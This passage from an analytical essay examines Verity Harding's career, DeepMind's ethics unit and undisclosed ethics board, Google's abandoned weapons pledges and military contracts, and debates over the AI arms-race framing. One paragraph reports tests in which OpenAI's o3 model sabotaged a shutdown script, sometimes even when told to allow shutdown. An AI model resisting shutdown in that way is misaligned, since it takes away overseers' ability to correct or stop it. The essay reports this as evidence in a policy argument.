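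The jurors wanted laws and independent auditors, which an ethics unit inside a company cannot supply. The RSA warned that ignoring the results of such an exercise could damage public trust. DeepMind published a blog post about its involvement, but there is no sign that it changed a product because of what the jurors said.

### What became of the unit and its fellows

Harding was still co-lead when she appeared with DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, in *AI for everyone*, an episode of the company's podcast. Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that DeepMind put Suleyman on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of the projects he led. With his leave, the unit seems to have lost a senior supporter who had spoken for it in the press when it launched.

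The unit's work also moved closer to DeepMind's own projects. An undated DeepMind job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes a team that works across the organisation on the likely consequences of its research. The person hired would help the life sciences teams write ethical guidelines. By September 2022 the company was describing its ethical review in terms of its own operating principles. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) applies them to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Slides from Google DeepMind (2024) describe two internal councils, one of which, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. The slides also list papers on the social risks of language models and the ethics of AI assistants, so the research continued after Harding left.

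This probably gave the ethicists more influence, since an ethicist who works with a project team can change a product before its release. But it also made their work harder for outsiders to follow, because outsiders can read a research paper but can't see an objection raised in a meeting. DeepMind did not mention the fellows in its later description of the unit. One of them, Manyika, went on to become a senior vice-president at Google's parent company.

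### The unpublished ethics board

The unit was separate from the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Silicon Republic, citing The Guardian, says the board first met in early 2016, but that its members and what it discussed remained unknown. TechCentral.ie quotes The Guardian as saying that DeepMind would not publicly confirm whether the board had officially met. The unit at least had named leaders and fellows. Because the board was part of the deal, it might have had some authority over the company, but outsiders could not tell whether it used any.

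According to Silicon Republic, Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch criticised DeepMind when the unit launched. She wanted the company to name the board's members or explain its refusal, and she asked how it could fund impartial research into the ethics of a technology it hoped to profit from.

There are still decent reasons to have such a unit. Outsiders usually learn about a system after its release, while colleagues can see it years earlier and understand how it works. The RSA jury also suggests that a company can fund a study without dictating its findings, provided that somebody else runs it. But these are mostly benefits for research and advice. Holding a company to account requires the power to obtain information it would rather withhold and to penalise it when it behaves badly. The ICO had those legal powers when it investigated the Royal Free. A unit staffed and funded by DeepMind did not,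 so Lomas's doubt was justified even if everybody in the unit meant well.

### The weapons commitments

DeepMind and Google both made fairly specific public promises about weapons in 2018, so weapons are a good test of how long such promises last. No source connects Harding with drafting or signing either company's promises.

Google's promise resulted from staff protests over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help with targeting. Several employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles that listed things Google would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the wording on weapons, which covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. The list also ruled out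 surveillance that violated international norms.

In July 2018, DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a separate pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. More than 160 companies and organisations joined. According to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), they promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support others in doing so. Conn's definition of these weapons excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons.

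So neither promise ruled out military work in general. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google supplies AI tools to the Israeli military under a contract called Project Nimbus. That contract was running while the 2018 list was still in force.

Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post explaining why, was by Hassabis and Manyika (Fortune, 2025). Hassabis had signed the pledge, and Manyika had been a fellow of Harding's unit. The post replaced the list with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google would now stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and judge each piece of work by whether its benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Outsiders could no longer check compliance by looking at a contract,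 because only Google is in a position to make that judgment. EPIC, an American privacy group, called the new language vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had by then published their own frameworks. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security.

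The first reason is weak because the old wording already allowed for general-purpose products by referring to a technology's principal purpose. Deferring to international law does not replace the pledge either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had praised the signatories for adopting a policy that politicians had failed to put into effect, so the pledge was useful because it covered what the law did not. The argument about democracies is more serious. If hostile states are going to build AI weapons, a company that refuses to help its own government may leave the work to less careful suppliers. But that would justify working with armed forces under published limits, not removing the limits as Google did.

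In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as OpenAI and xAI had already done. Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, according to Fortune, but this time the company went ahead. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

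The agreement makes the 2018 pledge very hard to keep, but it does not prove that DeepMind has broken it, because it does not show that Gemini has guided an autonomous weapon. Google DeepMind's slides were still citing the pledge in September 2024. A researcher who campaigned inside the company against the deal and then resigned says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the contract has no restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance by AI, and is weaker than OpenAI's. In a version for Transformer, the researcher calls DeepMind an experiment in responsible corporate governance that had "finally failed".

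The writer is hardly neutral, but the history of the two promises supports much of this criticism. Google adopted its list when an employee revolt had made military work damaging to the company, and dropped it when management was ready to resist them. No one but the employees could enforce it. By August 2026 Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, had also left. A note added to the essay describes his decision as "honoring his pledge". In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned over the company's military contracts and urged her colleagues to "stay human".

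## Harding's later view of the companies' role in policy

When Google dropped its weapons list in 2025, Harding had been gone from DeepMind for about four years and had become a critic of the AI industry, more for how it talks about AI than for what it builds. In 2023 she criticized talk of human extinction. By 2026 she was criticizing the idea of an arms race between the United States and China, for which she held the large laboratories partly responsible.

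### Extinction as a distraction

Harding wrote *Beware the Squirrel* in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She argues that worries about AI killing everyone distract people from real problems. She had thought the "fearmongers" were by then mostly on the fringe, until a chatbot with a human-sounding voice frightened a new audience. She is also unfriendly towards effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think AI could wipe out humanity.

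In a podcast interview, which Marshall (2024) wrote up as *Who's responsible for AI?*, Harding called talk of extinction "very unhelpful" because it obscures more pressing concerns and more exciting uses. She said that when she started at DeepMind, she wanted people to stop picturing the Terminator and think of AI as a tool. The worries she considered realistic were bias, accountability, security and safety.

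This argument about where attention should go works only if the danger is remote, and some of the evidence since 2023 suggests that it is not. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite these tests in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay that opposes Harding's later views for different reasons. The tests were contrived, and resisting shutdown in a laboratory is very different from killing everyone, but the results make it harder to dismiss the idea of a system escaping human control as something from a film.

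The people giving the warnings have changed too. In September 2026, Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind employee, wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time might be running out, according to New Vision's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the rival laboratory Anthropic, had spoken out the week before, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). Their warnings don't show how likely extinction is, but Chughtai had worked at the laboratory where Harding ran policy, so it is no longer fair to say that such fears come from "the fringe".

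Fear of extinction also does not have to lead to an arms race. Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026) reports a leading researcher's warning that the race itself could end in extinction. The people Harding calls a distraction agree with her about the arms race.

### The book's view of the industry

In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Harding argues that society should take the lead in deciding what AI is for. She uses the histories of the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet to show that democracies have managed new technologies before. In a summary, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding says inventions are political from the start, because politics and culture determine whose work gets funded and how society regulates it. Technical knowledge may not help anyone decide whether AI should be used in a particular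 part of life, so people without it can still have a valid opinion.

Her 2017 post launching the ethics unit started from the same claim but placed the responsibility on technologists. Seven years later, she thought the decision should not be left to them.

Harding is fairly harsh about the industry's character. Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore who reviewed the book in *Silicon Sovereigns*, says she draws on her own experience to describe technology companies as short on compromise and humility. A reviewer on the news site Nordot quotes her as writing, "Trust is waning. Greed is winning." She traces the loss of trust first to Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by democratic governments, and then to companies whose business depends on collecting vast amounts of personal data.

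The Nordot reviewer still thinks Harding is too easy on the companies. The reviewer says that her book has nothing on making them pay more tax or on the electricity AI uses, and no serious plan for government oversight, and that she advises readers who want to make a difference to write to their representatives, talk to school officials or join a union. Her advice to businesses is similarly gentle. In *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, an interview for the BCG Henderson Institute, a management consultancy's research arm, she gives four principles for AI that a company could accept without changing anything: peaceful intent, embracing limitations, purpose over profit and societal trust.

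Chesterman objects that although Harding wants wide public participation, the historical successes she cites depended heavily on a few powerful people, including three American presidents and Margaret Thatcher. The American space programme, her model of public leadership, now depends largely on Elon Musk, who is also a major figure in AI. Chesterman also uses figures to show how hard it would be for the public to take charge. A Stanford index tracked dozens of significant AI models, and industry produced all but three of those released in 2022. In 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

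IVF is the most useful of the three cases for dealing with companies. Britain licensed research on embryos and banned experiments on them more than fourteen days after fertilisation, a limit that an inspector can check. Chesterman points out that IVF had an unusually clear purpose, whereas AI has thousands. No single limit would therefore work for all of AI, but a legislature could still set a limit for a particular use, such as the AI surveillance that Harding wants governments to crack down on.

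### From "who it serves" to "complicit"

Harding made an early version of her arms race argument in a November 2023 interview, the University of Cambridge's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* She complained of a "creeping acceptance" that AI was a national security battle somebody had to win, and suggested asking where the idea had come from and "who it serves". She blamed national governments and leaders, whose egos she said got in the way of progress, but did not accuse the companies. Around the time of the book's launch, she conceded that there was "some truth" in the arms race story, according to The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*.

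In an interview WIRED published in July 2026, Harding told Khalili that when she was at DeepMind, people had expected to deal with AI's dangers through international cooperation, but over time they began to describe a "civilizational battle" between the West and China. She said some made this shift because they sincerely believed the technology would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so democracies should "hold the keys". Others, she said, opposed regulation and found China a useful bogeyman, because they could tell lawmakers that any rule would let China win.

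Events then reinforced the idea of an AI arms race. ChatGPT made politicians pay attention to AI, the pandemic had closed borders, and the war in Ukraine made talk of AI weapons feel real. People thought back to the Cold War, the last arms race they remembered, and started comparing AI to a nuclear weapon.

When Khalili asked whether the major laboratories were complicit in the move from collaboration to competition, Harding replied, "They are." Talking about an arms race "accrues power to them", she said, because a company that describes its technology as uniquely powerful and new can claim that only it has the answer. She expects the race to end in excessive government control of AI, less safe systems, and "vassal states" that have to choose a superpower. She sees the Trump administration's nationalist language and its attempt to put export controls on American models as signs that this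 is already happening.

She also made the case in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology she led at Cambridge that was published on 29 June, nine days before the WIRED interview. Its contributors include the military historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), but thinks the arms race framing encourages nationalism and pushes smaller countries aside. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her essay, in which she writes that AI has no finish line. Leaders who believe in one, she argues, follow the single rule "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", which makes the framing a self-fulfilling prophecy.

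Harding would rather compare AI to the Space Race, which produced the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. It is a good example of rivals cooperating while they compete. But it is also a problem for her argument about language, since the rivals agreed to the treaty even though they were in a race and people called it one.

Her memory of a cooperative period also needs some correction. Governments did work together while she was at DeepMind, as with the OECD AI Principles. But talk of a race had already begun by 2017, when Xi and Putin made statements about leading in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing to China to the same year. So the idea was at least five years old when ChatGPT spread it to a much larger audience.

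### What the companies did in Washington

Transformer supplies much of the evidence that Harding's interview lacks. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

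The companies used similar language in public documents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes what three developers told the White House when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", Anthropic cited China's efforts to build powerful systems, and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, to support requests that included faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

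*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry and linked unrestricted development to American values, a link that several senators then repeated. One chief executive warned senators against adopting the kind of regulation China had.

So Harding is right that companies promoted the race, but the two motives she gives leave out that some companies also had products to sell. Palantir and Scale AI, which supply software and data services to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Both won large contracts, with Palantir's worth up to $10 billion. When Khalili asked whether money was the corrupting influence, Harding said the speed and amount of it had an impact but could not explain everything.

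"The labs" is also a rather broad target, because AI companies disagree about policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on selling chips to China so that democracies get powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both companies want America to win, but each favors a policy that would suit its own business.

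It is harder to show that talk of an AI race gives the laboratories lasting power. Khalili notes that the Trump administration had just effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest model from the market. If AI is as important to national security as the companies say, a government has good reason to take control of it, and Harding predicts that this will happen. The companies may have gained short-term favours with an argument that will lead governments to take away their independence.

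Some of this evidence comes from a small group of connected people. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Harding named in 2023 as one of Cambridge's thought leaders on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim that Americans created nearly all of the race narrative. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, helped pay for think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy on China. But the submissions and the Senate testimony are public, so the case that companies pushed the race narrative doesn't depend on trusting these writers. The case that the companies caused American policy is weaker, because officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

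### Whether the rivalry is real

Dodge and Hochberg reject nearly everything Harding wants. Michaela Dodge works at an American defence policy institute, and Michael Hochberg is a semiconductor entrepreneur and visiting scholar at Cambridge. In their view, the United States and China have incompatible aims for the world, and AI is a means to pursue them. They argue that China would sign an AI agreement because American courts would enforce it while the Communist Party ignored it, and because China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They call international AI governance "an attack vector" and want the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to chips, cloud computing, software and talent.

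They also object on practical grounds that inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that inspectors could count. This is a strong argument against a treaty that caps what AI systems can do, which Harding has never asked for. In 2023 she thought a United Nations treaty on AI was unlikely, and suggested cooperating on climate science and jointly rejecting lethal autonomous weapons.

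Dodge and Hochberg's better argument against Harding is about shared research. They cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Shared work on AI for food or medicine could be diverted in the same way. Harding would have to say which projects are safe to share, but so far she has named subjects for research without giving rules for choosing projects. She does not appear to have published a reply to Dodge and Hochberg. Her general answer to people who stress security is that competition is "normal and healthy" and can exist alongside cooperation.

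Much depends on China's aims. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The latest five-year plan commits only to exploring paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted attempt to pool computing power. This is good evidence that there is no race to build AGI first. It doesn't show that China is harmless, because a state can use ordinary AI for spying or war.

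There is also a little direct evidence that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

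Other writers accept the word "race" without wanting anyone to win. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. His concern is that nobody regulates either. Harding's account of the framing is more persuasive against politicians who treat the race as a reason to remove rules than against someone who sees it as a reason to write them.

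### A coalition of middle powers

Harding's main proposal is that countries between the superpowers and the smallest states should band together. She told Khalili the group could include Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom. India would bring an enormous number of users, the United Kingdom talent and start-ups, and Canada critical minerals. No member could build everything AI needs on its own, but together they could bargain with the United States and China using things those countries want.

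Liu (2026) sets out the next phase of Harding's Cambridge project in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. The supply chain for AI runs from energy and silicon to chips, data centres and engineers, and many countries control some narrow part of it. For example, nobody can produce advanced chips without machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Liu wants small groups of countries to combine such strengths so that no superpower can easily coerce them.

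These countries, however, keep joining American groups. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. Half of Harding's six countries are therefore included, if France counts through the EU, which joined in June 2026 despite initial French opposition. Brookings concludes that middle powers still side with Washington by default where they have built nothing of their own. This could be an argument for Harding's coalition, but it also shows how much easier it is to join an existing arrangement than to build a new one.

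In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) suggest a different ambition for middle powers, which they think can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. A country can start doing this by itself. But if the best models are American, using them widely increases its dependence on the United States, which Harding's coalition is supposed to fix.

### Where Harding speaks from

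Besides her academic work, Harding advises chief executives and public figures on AI strategy through Formation Advisory, a consultancy she founded, according to the Bennett School's biography. The firm tells customers that theoretical knowledge isn't enough and that they need advisers who have "shaped AI's evolution firsthand". That pitch is in tension with her complaint that gatekeeping discourages ordinary people from having opinions about AI.

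Formation Advisory also carries a testimonial from AI2050, a programme at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Schmidt chaired the American commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and warned about China's progress. The work evidently hasn't stopped Harding from attacking the arms race idea, but she has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the kind of people she criticises.

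She has also moved between government and industry. As Clegg's adviser, she worked on legislation to update the security services' powers for the digital age. She then joined Google, where she explained privacy and civil liberties to politicians after the Snowden disclosures. In the interview that Marshall wrote up, she said there was a huge gap in knowledge about technology between politicians and technologists, and that more people needed to speak both languages. Clegg later moved into industry too, as president of global affairs at Meta. While in that post he endorsed her book, and Hoopla reproduces the endorsement.

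The same thing happens in Washington. Transformer names Sriram Krishnan, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, formerly of Scale AI, among Trump's AI officials. Harding's defence of such moves is reasonable up to a point, since governments do need the knowledge. But people who understand both policy and technology have often learned about the technology from a company with something to gain.

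Harding's criticism of the industry has not so far extended to DeepMind's conduct while she worked there. In the published highlights of the 2024 podcast interview, she calls Demis Hassabis "visionary and inspirational" and describes the policy and ethics teams she helped to found, but does not mention the Royal Free ruling or the secret ethics board. With Khalili, she treats the DeepMind years as a cooperative period before the rivalry. Chesterman and the Nordot reviewer both discuss her criticism of the industry, but neither mentions any criticism of DeepMind.

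Yet her description of the first motive for the race fits her former employer quite well. Hassabis and Manyika explained Google's decision to drop its weapons list in 2025 by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Harding told Khalili that the major laboratories were complicit, but she did not say whether she meant Google DeepMind.
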